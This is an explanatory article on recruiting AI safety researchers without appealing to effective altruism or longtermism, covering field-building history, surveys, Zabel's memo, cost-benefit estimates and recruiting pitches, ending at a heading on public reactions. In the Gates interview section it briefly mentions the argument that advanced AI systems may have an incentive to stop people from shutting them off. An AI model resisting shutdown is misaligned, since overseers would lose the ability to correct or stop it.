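# Recruiting AI safety researchers without effective altruist or longtermist philosophy

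## How AI safety came to recruit through effective altruism

AI safety is a small, young field of research and policy work that aims to reduce the risks of artificial intelligence. The career guide *Building the field of AI safety* estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. Many early members came through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Since about 2022, recruiters have increasingly approached students and professionals directly, through clubs, courses and fellowships (fixed-term programmes that train people or pair them with a mentor) devoted to AI safety alone. People who join this way don't have to adopt a moral philosophy first.

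### The terms of the debate

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Its members like to compare ways of doing good. In 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), Hazem Hassan, president of the EA club at the University of Pennsylvania, compares training a guide dog for a blind American, which cost about $40,000 in 2013, with surgery for trachoma, an eye disease, which cost under $20. The money for one dog could have spared some 2,000 people from blindness. A student who finds this convincing has accepted that good causes compete, and that money and careers should go where they achieve most.

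Longtermism extends the comparison to people not yet born. It is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because most people who will ever live may live then. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 billion people will be born if humanity survives, and that a project lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. The project would save 0.0001 × 800 billion, or 80 million, lives in expectation. Compared with numbers like that, global poverty becomes "a rounding error", Wharton School professor Brian Berkey told 34th Street Magazine. Berkey, who has supported EA since its early days, does not accept this reasoning and sees strong arguments for improving existing lives over creating new ones.

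An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Funders often prefer a wider category, global catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy but that humanity could survive. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety and EA work.

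Safety work is research or other work meant mainly to reduce the risks of AI, while capabilities work is meant mainly to make AI systems more powerful. The two can overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better product. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, employ people to do both kinds of work.

"Near-term risk" causes the most confusion, because people use it to mean two things. Some mean an AI disaster that could, within years, kill or disempower people now alive. Others mean the damage that AI already does through bias, fraud or unsafe products. According to Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), Paul Edwards, who helped design a Stanford class on human extinction in 2018, expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous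 weapons, but found some of them more worried that AI would destroy mankind. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, complains in the same article that talk of extinction has "hijacked" the conversation and drawn attention away from problems such as racist mortgage algorithms. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replies that both problems stem from systems that do not behave as their programmers intended.

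Neither side of that dispute needs longtermism. A recruiter can tell students that AI may kill them, or that it already treats people around them unfairly, without mentioning future generations. But the two pitches point to different research and probably attract different people. Someone who proposes recruiting on near-term risk could mean either one, so it is worth asking which.

### The route through an EA group

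On the older route, students joined an EA group, often because of another cause. Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford student profiled by the Anchorage Daily News, cared about animal welfare and meat alternatives, and at first found it hard to believe that AI could eradicate humanity. In the group, students met arguments about the far future, perhaps in a reading group that gave away copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. They then compared threats by how bad each would be, how many people already worked on it, and whether one more person could make a difference. AI ranked high, partly because so few people worked on it. Finally, they looked for jobs in AI safety, with help from friends in the group, careers advisers and grants.

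Ryan Kidd came to AI safety through effective altruism. In Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), Kidd describes helping to run the EA group at the University of Queensland during a physics doctorate. Kidd's interests moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter and then, after reading *The Precipice*, to AI. After rejections from two research institutes, Kidd joined the pilot round of MATS, a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and now co-leads the program.

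For years it made sense to recruit AI safety researchers through effective altruism (EA), though it was a roundabout way to staff a branch of computer science. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote that there was little status or money in AI risk when the foundation began to prioritize it in 2016. The case for worrying rested on arguments about machines that did not yet exist, so anyone who changed career for it had to be willing to act on an abstract argument and put up with colleagues who thought it silly. EA groups had already brought such people together. The field was still small as late as 2022, when Evan Osgood, a high-school student at a summer programme in Berkeley, learned that the world had around 100 AI safety researchers, against thousands working on capabilities, according to 34th Street Magazine.

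EA also gave its members a reason to recruit. Bergal, who makes grants for this kind of work at Coefficient Giving, describes a "multiplier effect" in which someone who persuades one equally talented friend to spend a career on the problem nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. This holds only if friends can be persuaded and the recruiter's own work would not have been far more valuable. Thinking this way can also damage the friendships that recruiting depends on. Crystal Lin, a former co-president of the EA club at the University of Toronto, quit the post and told 34th Street Magazine, "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt."

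Students still reach AI safety through EA, though the argument they encounter there has changed. Hassan, who discovered EA in high school, grew worried about AI while reading the movement's online forums and reviving a club that had emptied out. Hassan is considering a move into AI safety because of a forecasting study in which, 34th Street Magazine reports, even sceptical forecasters gave a 7.6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Hassan likens this to guessing a number from one to thirteen, with half of everybody dying if the guess is right. The comparison slightly overstates the forecast, which also counted a collapse in world happiness without mass death as a catastrophe. But most of the people in Hassan's example are alive today, so Hassan's reason for working on the problem does not depend on longtermism.

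### What surveys show about how people arrived

The best-known figures come from Open Philanthropy's 2020 and 2023 surveys, each of a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. According to Bergal, the 329 respondents in 2023 were employees of AI labs, staff of technical, policy and recruiting organizations, and promising people early in their careers. Open Philanthropy asked them to name the four most important influences on their current career path, without giving them a list to choose from, and university groups came first.

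| Influence named among the top four, 2023 | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours (careers advice) | 20% | 66 |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk and rationality | 11% | 37 |
| William MacAskill's writing on EA and longtermism | 5% | 17 |
| Peter Singer's writing on ethics | 4% | 14 |
| MATS | 2% | 6 |
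| AGI Safety Fundamentals online course | 2% | 5 |

60% of respondents named at least one programme or organization that Open Philanthropy was funding. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the survey as evidence that the field would have grown much less without field-building, which is deliberate work to increase the number and quality of people in it. 80,000 Hours also attributes some of the growth to the rise of large language models.

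Bergal warns that her team found the survey's respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that themselves recruit, and that people answering a funder's survey may have had the funder's projects in mind. The survey was unlikely to reach a researcher who came to safety from an ordinary computer science department and never met anyone in this network. A person's account of what influenced them is also weak evidence of counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group.

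The survey's "university group" category covers both EA groups and AI safety groups, and the answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, when clubs devoted to AI safety were only beginning. Many of the 82 people, probably most, must have meant an EA group. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which helps students found new AI safety groups, cites the result in support of its plans. The survey does support the idea that student groups can change people's careers, but it is much weaker evidence that groups without EA do so equally well.

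Many people who took the older route had technical training. In Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, 68% of respondents had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with roughly 45% of Harvard undergraduates in 2015. Bergal has the impression, though she gives no count, that many more people came in through EA before 2023 and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly.

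### From EA groups to AI safety groups

The main dates are these.

- 2016: Open Philanthropy began to prioritize existential risks from AI, and 80,000 Hours ranked AI as its top problem.
- Early 2022: organizers started dedicated AI safety clubs at Oxford and MIT, where EA groups already existed.
- Summer 2022: Mukobi announced Stanford AI Alignment. In September Mukobi advertised its seminar to student mailing lists with a warning of "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment" and an offer of free boba tea. According to Anchorage Daily News, the email mentioned neither EA nor longtermism.
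- November 2022: the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and with it the reputation of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of EA's largest donors. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month.
- Mid-2023: AI safety groups existed on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, published a memo on recruiting without longtermism.
- Autumn 2023: Open Philanthropy advertised jobs on its Global Catastrophic Risks team, "formerly known as the Longtermism team". The openings in Open Philanthropy's *AMA*, an online question session about the hiring round, included separate posts for AI safety capacity-building and for university groups.
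- December 2023: the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports EA groups, planned to move its help for AI safety groups into an independent organization.
- March 2025: 80,000 Hours turned its main effort to AI.
- 2026: 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States had an AI safety group, by the count of the AI Safety Seeding Initiative.

Standalone AI safety groups, those not run as part of an EA group, thus appeared before both the FTX scandal and ChatGPT, so those events can at most have sped up a change already under way. Because both happened in the same month, their effects are hard to separate. The new groups also kept ties to EA. Mukobi came to AI through an EA club before founding a group that did not advertise the connection, and Open Philanthropy paid many of the student leaders. Covarrubias was an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism when he wrote the plan for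 separation, *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (2023). He wanted the work to have a separate public identity, especially if many future organizers came from outside the usual EA networks. Recruits could now join without going through EA, but much of the money and advice behind their groups still came from it.

80,000 Hours made a similar move in 2025, announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. Its leaders judged that by 2030 frontier labs could plausibly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. They also thought there was limited time to influence the technology before laws and norms settled. They promised more writing and video on AI risk, more headhunting for safety jobs, and little or no new research into careers unrelated to AI. Older articles would stay online, and the job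 board would still list other jobs, though with a higher bar for inclusion.

80,000 Hours still uses EA values to set its priorities and wants its readers to use them too. It singles out scope sensitivity, which means caring about a problem in proportion to its size. It considers such habits of thought especially important for people in AI companies, where well-meaning staff can accidentally do great harm.

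Some readers objected, and one wanted a separate brand for the AI work so that people not yet persuaded about AI would still have a trusted place to start. A reply from 80,000 Hours conceded that a narrower focus might lose some of its traditional audience and could even reduce its effect on AI. But the change might also reach people the old approach had missed. Nobody in the exchange had figures on which group is larger.

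### Three hopes and three worries

Recruiters who leave EA out mainly hope to reach a larger and more varied pool of candidates. There are signs that this pool exists. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Some researchers outside the movement keep their distance because of how it recruits. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares the feeling to suspicion of "someone who’s trying to recruit you to their religion". Recruiters also hope that a club that never carried EA's name will suffer less from EA scandals, such as a donor going to prison. Finally, they hope to save time, because students can start learning machine learning without first deciding what we owe to future generations. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative says that talented students often go from vague interest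 to a full-time job in six to twelve months.

The worry about motives comes from the field's success. In 2016, people had little to gain from AI safety except the work itself, so those who joined were mostly sincere. Now the field is fashionable and can pay well, so organizers can no longer infer much about people's motives from their interest in it.

People also worry that recruits will move into capabilities work and take their training with them, a concern that predates the new route. One commenter on Bergal's post says earlier recruiting on existential risk helped lead to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and concludes that it has probably done more harm than good so far. Bergal replies that anyone who blames recruitment for the labs must also credit it with the wider movement to prevent catastrophe, and that recruitment now adds far more to safety than to capabilities.

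The remaining worry is about prioritization, which means choosing the problems where work would most reduce risk. The EA route was slow, but it trained people to ask how large a problem is and who else is working on it. Someone who arrives through an interest in language models may be just as able and well-meaning, but may still spend five years on a question whose answer would not make anyone safer.

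## Making the case for AI safety without longtermism

The case for AI safety can rest on two claims, that advanced AI has a real chance of killing or disempowering most people now alive and that more people working on safety would lower that chance. Anyone who accepts both and cares about other people has a reason to help, whatever they think about future generations. This argument plainly supports doing more about AI risk than the world does now. It is harder to settle whether the argument also supports telling a particular student to spend a career on safety when that student could save lives some other way.

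### Zabel's memo

Claire Zabel's *EA and Longtermism* (2023) is the fullest statement of the argument. She wrote it in July 2022 for people attending a retreat and published it in June 2023. She drew on her experience running Open Philanthropy's programme for expanding the longtermist part of EA, but offered the argument as her own hypothesis, not the foundation's position.

Zabel began by describing what recruiters asked newcomers to accept. Under the EA frame, you help whoever you can help most, even if you feel no attachment to them and their problems don't move you. Under the longtermist frame, those are mostly beings who will live far in the future and be very unlike you. She worried that many able people found this too utilitarian or philosophical, and that they might express agreement but then do something that excited them more. The word "longtermism" also suggested sustainability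 and distant concerns, which was misleading when the people using it expected transformative technology soon.

Zabel's alternative was to start with the danger. If existential risks are plausible and close, a small group of people being reckless with technology might kill you and the people you love and destroy everything you have worked for. Trying to stop this is good and noble. She thought most people already share this morality, which is why so many popular stories are about saving the world.

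Zabel also asked readers to imagine that everyone working on existential risk woke up with no memory of how they had entered the field, and then heard the arguments that the risks might be imminent. They would hardly decide that the best way to recruit help was to teach people a demanding moral philosophy first. Zabel suspected that her colleagues overrated this approach because they had entered the field that way themselves, had done well and liked the people it attracted. She granted that the case for change would have been much weaker ten years earlier, when the risks seemed remote and the argument for working on them relied more on concern for the far future. Since then, AI had visibly improved, more credible people had explained the danger, and COVID-19 had shown that respected institutions could handle a crisis very badly.

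Some of Zabel's reasons concerned fairness. People who join what looks like an accessible way of doing good may feel let down when they find that its leaders mostly hope they will work on AI. People who work on global health or animal welfare may resent another cause taking over their conferences and damaging their reputations. A group that puts existential risk in its name avoids both problems. Zabel also observed that people with no interest in EA do much of the valuable work in global health and animal welfare, and she expected the same to be possible for existential risk.

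Zabel took most seriously the counterargument that, in 2022, she knew of relatively few people working full time on AI or biosecurity who had come for existential risk alone, though she noted on publication that this had become less true. Surprisingly many had come through EA, even allowing for how hard EA had recruited. Some colleagues also wanted people with altruistic and cosmopolitan values to be close to such powerful technology. Others thought "existential risk" was an awkward category and that recruiters should pitch AI or biosecurity directly. Zabel partly agreed with the latter, and standalone AI safety groups have since taken their approach.

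Zabel proposed only a medium-sized shift of effort for a few years, with EA recruitment continuing alongside, and she did not want to retire the words "effective altruism" and "longtermism". She also conceded that EA's goals and the prevention of extinction could diverge, for instance over the welfare of digital minds. Two years later, William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading advocate of longtermism, argued for a broader EA movement in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025). He wrote that her advice may have been good at the time but that the shift had since gone too far, and Zabel agreed that it had.

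### How likely a catastrophe has to be

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher whose 2022 essay Zabel cites as a forerunner of her memo, argued that people should accept most of EA's practical conclusions if they believe either that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in their lifetime, or that biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance means 8 million. Nanda was sceptical of utilitarianism and cared more about people now alive than about distant generations, but found that neither view changed what he should work on. In a comment on *We should say more than x-risk is high*, he called longtermism "bad marketing and unnecessarily exclusionary".

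The blogger Scott Alexander had made a similar case that April in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (Alexander, 2022). He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that forecast is right, anyone under about 50 should worry about their own death, not just the deaths of remote descendants. Alexander also argued that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagree about what to do. To find a case where they would, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and taking a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to a short-termist, while a longtermist strongly prefers the chance to prevent the war. He doubted that real choices are ever so finely balanced.

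But a threshold for danger is not enough to make the case. A 1% risk is a reason to change career only if people can reduce it, and Nanda did not calculate how much a career or a donation would reduce it.

### The cost-benefit case for governments

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate the risk of catastrophe and how far spending could reduce it. They apply cost-benefit analysis to the United States, the method by which governments ordinarily decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost.

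1. They take Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade.
2. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population that will stay below 9 billion until 2035. An American's chance of dying in one over the next decade is then about 5/9 × 1.85%, or roughly 1%. This is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
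3. They list measures that run from prototype vaccines to AI safety research, which together would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the whole package would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation.
4. The US Department of Transportation values each life saved through small reductions in many people's risk at $7 million or more. At $7 million, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

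About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. Their share is worth about $517 billion, so the package's benefits exceed its cost even without counting foreigners or future generations. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

The least certain number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Nobody has measured this effect, although one in a thousand sounds like a low bar. On their cautious assumptions, the package's costs exceed its benefits if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points.

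Shulman and Thornley also think longtermism is the wrong argument to put to a government, because it "overshoots". If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, then a government should impose enormous burdens on living people for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would throw out a government that, for example, cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization. Under a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them, and Shulman and Thornley argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy.

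Their argument shows that a democracy should spend more, but it helps someone choosing a career less. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, so if it cost $400 billion, each life would cost at most $80,000. That is far less than a transport department would pay to save a life. But GiveWell, which evaluates charities by how much good they do per dollar, estimated in 2022 that a donor could save a life for about $4,500 by paying for things like malaria nets. Someone who wants to save as many people alive today as possible has to compare safety work with that.

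### What one career is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a worker with 40 years left to live could cut the risk of human extinction by one in a hundred million over a career. Forty years is about 1.26 billion seconds, so the worker's expected personal gain is about 13 seconds of life. Turning down a more enjoyable job for those 13 seconds alone would be a terrible trade. Including twenty friends and relatives, and valuing their lives as highly as the worker's own, raises the total to about four minutes.

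The same career saves 80 lives in expectation among the 8 billion people now alive. It will almost certainly save nobody, but it has a very small chance of helping to save everyone. Most people would consider 80 lives an excellent result for a career, even if they had no view about the distant future. If 800 billion people will be born provided humanity survives, the career also saves 8,000 future lives in expectation. Longtermism makes the case a hundred times stronger by counting those lives too.

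The line that AI might kill you and everyone you love explains why the danger is real and close, but it is misleading if it suggests that a selfish person has reason to work on the problem, because one worker changes the danger so little. Lifland (2022) likewise argues in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* that people who cared only about themselves and their families would do better to enjoy the time they have. The necessary concern for strangers need not come from EA. A researcher named Vanessa, commenting on Zabel's memo, had made preventing AI catastrophe a life mission while rejecting utilitarianism and putting family and friends far above strangers. Part of Vanessa's reason was a strong commitment to cooperating with others.

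How far the argument stretches depends on the one-in-a-hundred-million figure, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way.

| Cut in extinction risk from one career | Worker's own expected gain | Living people saved, in expectation | Donation to GiveWell-style charities that would save as many | Future people saved, if 800 billion are to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 2 minutes | 800 | $3.6 million | 80,000 |
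| 1 in 100 million | 13 seconds | 80 | $360,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 second | 8 | $36,000 | 800 |

In the middle row, a worker who gave $9,000 a year for 40 years would save as many living people as the safety career does. If only living people count, that career is better than an ordinary job, but not clearly better than an ordinary job with generous donations. In the bottom row, the donor does far more good unless future people count. Nanda's 1% threshold matters here too, because removing a ten-millionth of a 10% risk puts someone in the middle row, while removing the same fraction of a 1% risk puts them in the bottom one.

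The middle row may well understate each worker's effect. At that rate, a thousand workers would together reduce the risk by only one in 100,000. If a thousand workers lowered a 10% risk to 9.9%, each would reduce it by an average of one in a million, which equals 8,000 living people saved in expectation. It is harder to say whether the next recruit would do as well as the average.

### Comparison with other ways to save lives

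Lifland, a forecaster, ran the comparison in dollars in August 2022 because it seemed suspicious to him that the same work ranked first whether or not future people counted. For AI, he started with an older 80,000 Hours estimate that an extra $100 million a year might reduce the risk by 1%. He assumed 30 years of spending and took the 1% to mean a hundredth of Ord's 10% risk estimate. On those assumptions, $3 billion would save 8 million lives (8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1), at $375 each.

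| Cause | Rough cost of saving one living person, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| Reducing existential risk from AI | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Reducing existential risk from biology | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health charities | $4,500 |

AI ranks first, but Lifland thought the estimates could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred and treated the causes as roughly equal. The animal estimate depends on how much a chicken's suffering matters compared with a person's, and experts disagree wildly about that.

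The comments on his post mostly made AI safety look less cost-effective. One commenter, Ben, who had written about the question for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk probably does 10 to 100 times more good than later billions. That would raise Lifland's estimate from $375 a life to between $3,750 and $37,500, and global health may well be the better buy. Another commenter noted that people alive today will grow old and die over the coming century anyway, so a catastrophe in 2090 would take few years of life from them. The second objection is weaker if the danger is close, as most people now recruiting for AI safety believe. The first has probably grown stronger, since the field has far more money and people than it had in 2022.

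Alexander replied that hardly anyone chooses this way, and that normal people wouldn't do a calculation to choose between keeping everyone they love alive and giving chickens bigger cages. He also admitted that his own longtermism was little more than a feeling that extinction would be worse than billions of deaths. Lifland answered that omitting this feeling from the original essay was a little dishonest if it was a large part of why people prioritized existential risk. He agreed that society should do more about AI whatever one thinks of the future, but he thought that strongly recommending a career in AI safety to individuals might require some concern for people not yet born.

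The case for AI safety need not require much longtermism. Ben guessed that putting existential risk first depends on valuing all future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one, and thought that common-sense ethics already gives weight to the future. In 2025 MacAskill wrote that longtermism was "not all that cruxy" for people with an ordinary level of concern for future generations. Personal fit can matter more than these philosophical views, so a gifted machine learning researcher with modest earning prospects should get different career advice than a banker would.

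Leaving future people out also changes which disasters matter. A plague that kills 99% of humanity is 99% as bad as extinction to someone who counts only the living, but it may be far less bad than extinction to a longtermist, because the survivors could recover. One commenter on Zabel's memo complained that recruiters who warn people about their families' deaths and then ignore nuclear war are confusing the two views. The complaint is weaker for AI, because many researchers expect a takeover to kill nearly everyone or nearly no one.

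### When counting only the living favours speed

Caring only about people alive today can also make someone want AI sooner. MacAskill warned of this in a 2022 reply to Alexander's essay. People who hear how powerful AI could be, and who don't care about the far future, may notice that safe AI could give them an extremely long and happy life, and decide that the risk is worth taking.

Suppose the worker with 40 years left would live another 400 if superintelligence arrived safely and cured ageing. If launching it today has a probability p of killing everyone, the worker's expected remaining lifespan is (1 − p) × 400 years, which is more than 40 whenever p is below 90%. When only living people count, the risk of extinction has to be weighed against their deaths from old age if superintelligence isn't launched. Counting future people makes a 90% chance of extinction a catastrophe in itself,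 because it would also prevent their lives.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has made influential longtermist arguments for preventing extinction, worked through more careful models of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and finds that existing people should often accept a high probability of catastrophe. In many of the models, the best plan is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. In the discussion under the online version, Bostrom says the paper's moral view is not the one he would endorse all things considered, only one component that a more plausible view might include. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

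This weakens the case for slowing down, but it doesn't make safety research less valuable. If living people stand to gain 400 years instead of 40, lowering the chance of disaster is worth ten times as much to each of them. However, as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out, selfish developers have reason to accept bigger gambles than humanity as a whole would, so giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce the risk. A recruiter who relies entirely on the interests of living people should expect some recruits to conclude that a faster launch is better.

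### The danger of fixing the pitch too early

MacAskill's deeper objection was that recruiters should promote their goals rather than the means they currently favour. People who give up beef for their health may eat more chicken, which is worse for animals. Environmentalists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s left their movement hostile to a useful source of clean energy. Similarly, people recruited only to stop AI from killing everyone might overlook a future in which AI obeys its makers and locks in bad values. And if AI progress slowed, longtermists would move to the next most important problem, while the other recruits might work on anything.

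A reader called OllieBase put a historical version of this to Zabel. Suppose EA had stopped explaining its principles in the early 2010s and simply told people that some charities are extremely effective, so they should earn money and donate it. That pitch would have been true, and simpler than teaching scope sensitivity and expected value, but the movement might then have taken much longer to notice AI, or missed it entirely. A pitch that leaves out the reasoning can recruit people for the best cause at the time but leave nobody looking for new ones.

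Zabel did not reply in the thread, but her memo had anticipated the worry. She accepted that her colleagues were still very uncertain about which strategies were best, but thought they were unlikely to stop believing that transformative technology could plausibly arrive soon, or that this possibility justified a strong focus on existential risk. OllieBase was partly persuaded, because priorities had not changed much in recent years. Events have so far supported her view, since the slowdown that MacAskill imagined in 2022 had not come by 2025, when he was writing about AI's "very rapid progress".

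Teaching longtermism first has its own drawback. As someone replied to MacAskill, a longtermist still has to be persuaded that AI is dangerous, and a person already persuaded of that hardly needs longtermism. Still, Jelle Donders, another of Zabel's commenters, pointed out that someone who joined to do the most good will take AI seriously for as long as it is the top priority, whereas someone who joined for AI has no particular reason to look for the next priority. Zabel's plan allows for this by keeping the EA route open, so that some people keep looking while others, who may never have heard of longtermism, work on AI.

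## Choosing what to say to potential recruits

Recruiters who leave out longtermism can choose from four common pitches: AI could soon cause a catastrophe, AI is already harming people, safety research is full of interesting problems, and AI safety is a good career. Most groups combine them. Researchers have tested several of these messages, but mostly by asking people whether they liked them or felt worried afterwards, which is weak evidence of who would go on to do safety work.

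### The four pitches

Mukobi's 2022 email to Stanford students made the catastrophe pitch bluntly, warning of human extinction. Zabel's memo was blunter still: "you and your loved ones might literally die". Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups, is milder. In *We're Hiring!* it describes its Global Challenges Project as a platform for top students to do research related to existential risks. The catastrophe pitch suits people from any field who already half suspect that AI is dangerous and want to do something about it. It also gives them a reason to care which problem they work on. But it depends on them accepting a disputed forecast at the outset, and it doesn't describe the daily work.

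Recruiters can focus on the harms AI already causes, which people can worry about without accepting a forecast. When students at the University of Buenos Aires started an AI safety group, they presented their course as covering AI's risks and its effects on society, without much emphasis on catastrophe. One of the regulars was a physics professor who had come to learn how to reduce bias in her research. This approach probably appeals most to people who have dealt with a faulty system in their own work and to those who distrust talk of catastrophe. It leaves out the organizers' main concern. A recruit who spends a career on biased software may do a lot of good, but that does little for a recruiter who wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

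Durham AI Safety's *AI Safety Project Support* makes a mostly technical pitch, offering students open problems in areas such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It adds that there isn't yet an overwhelming amount of literature to read, and that a project will teach useful research skills even if the student later changes their mind. People who love hard puzzles can start right away. But interesting problems aren't always important, and someone who came for the puzzles may find better ones in capabilities work. Sydney AI Safety tries to deal with this by discouraging applicants who want to spend the whole fellowship coding and skip the strategy discussions.

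The career pitch has become much stronger as money has entered the field. The *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* offers $3,850 a week for four months, or about $65,000, plus roughly $15,000 a month for computing and close mentorship from researchers at Anthropic, a frontier lab. More than 40% of the first cohort went on to join the company full time. Terms like these attract able people who have other good offers, as well as people who couldn't afford to work on safety unpaid. But a pitch based on these terms doesn't cover why the work matters, or what a fellow should do if the best job ever conflicts with the safest course of action.

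### What machine-learning researchers respond to

Vael Gates did the most detailed study of how AI researchers react to arguments about risk. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 researchers, choosing 92 from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Gates asked them when advanced AI would arrive, then tried out the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off.

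The researchers were split on both. Some thought that engineers would solve these problems during normal development or catch the faults in testing. Others were more worried about people misusing AI. Twenty-two percent thought humanity would never build AI of this kind, though the interviews shifted some people's views. Of the 30 who said "never" at any stage, nine also gave a date. Far fewer researchers can hold that position now, so a recruiter today has an advantage that Gates didn't.

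Of the 55 researchers who answered a question about working on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), 13 (24%) were potentially interested. The share among all 97 was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments. Nearly all of the 13 said they would need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive. Many of the others had their own research priorities, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems first. So even the researchers who took the danger seriously needed something like Durham's list of open problems.

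Five or six months later, 51% told Gates that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. Those figures are impressive for one conversation, but they are self-reports made to the person who did the persuading, and Gates had no comparison group. A long private talk with a well-prepared interviewer is far more persuasive than a poster, but most student groups can't offer one to everybody.

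For a follow-up, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Burns had about 28 randomly selected conference authors rate the same eight introductions to AI safety from 1 to 7 on how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each. Participants preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers. The favourite was Jacob Steinhardt's *More is Different for AI*, and the least popular was a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI. In their comments, participants objected to philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence. Gates and Burns noted that people in EA like Carlsmith's talk, and that they themselves think it is excellent.

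This evidence is useful but comes from a small pilot. The top two pieces had average liking scores of 5.7 and 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2, which is too close to rank them. Everyone received the readings in the same order, with the authors' names attached, and the second-favourite was a talk by Gates. Since the popular pieces differed from Carlsmith's in author and style as well as subject, the ratings can't show whether the topic of extinction put people off.

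Two readers raised more serious problems. One pointed out that the best-liked pieces were also less direct about existential risk, so gentler introductions might persuade more people to work on less relevant topics. Gates and Burns measured what researchers liked but not how much each piece changed their view of the danger. The other reader complained that Gates and Burns assumed the arguments were right and only the framing needed work. Knowledgeable researchers might have good reasons to disagree, and a recruiter who treats their objections only as feedback on the wording will miss those reasons.

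Some of the disagreement may still come from unfamiliarity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many highly skilled researchers had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Most researchers don't dismiss the risk, however. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the respondents to a large survey of the field gave at least a 5% probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, declined to take part because many of the questions were written from what he called the "AI-doomer" perspective. A survey that puts off researchers like him may overstate how worried the field is, and a recruiting poster written from that perspective can put them off too.

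### What the public responds to

Longtermism does badly as a slogan. In 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organization that often studies EA, published three pilot studies of how people react to EA's ideas and causes.

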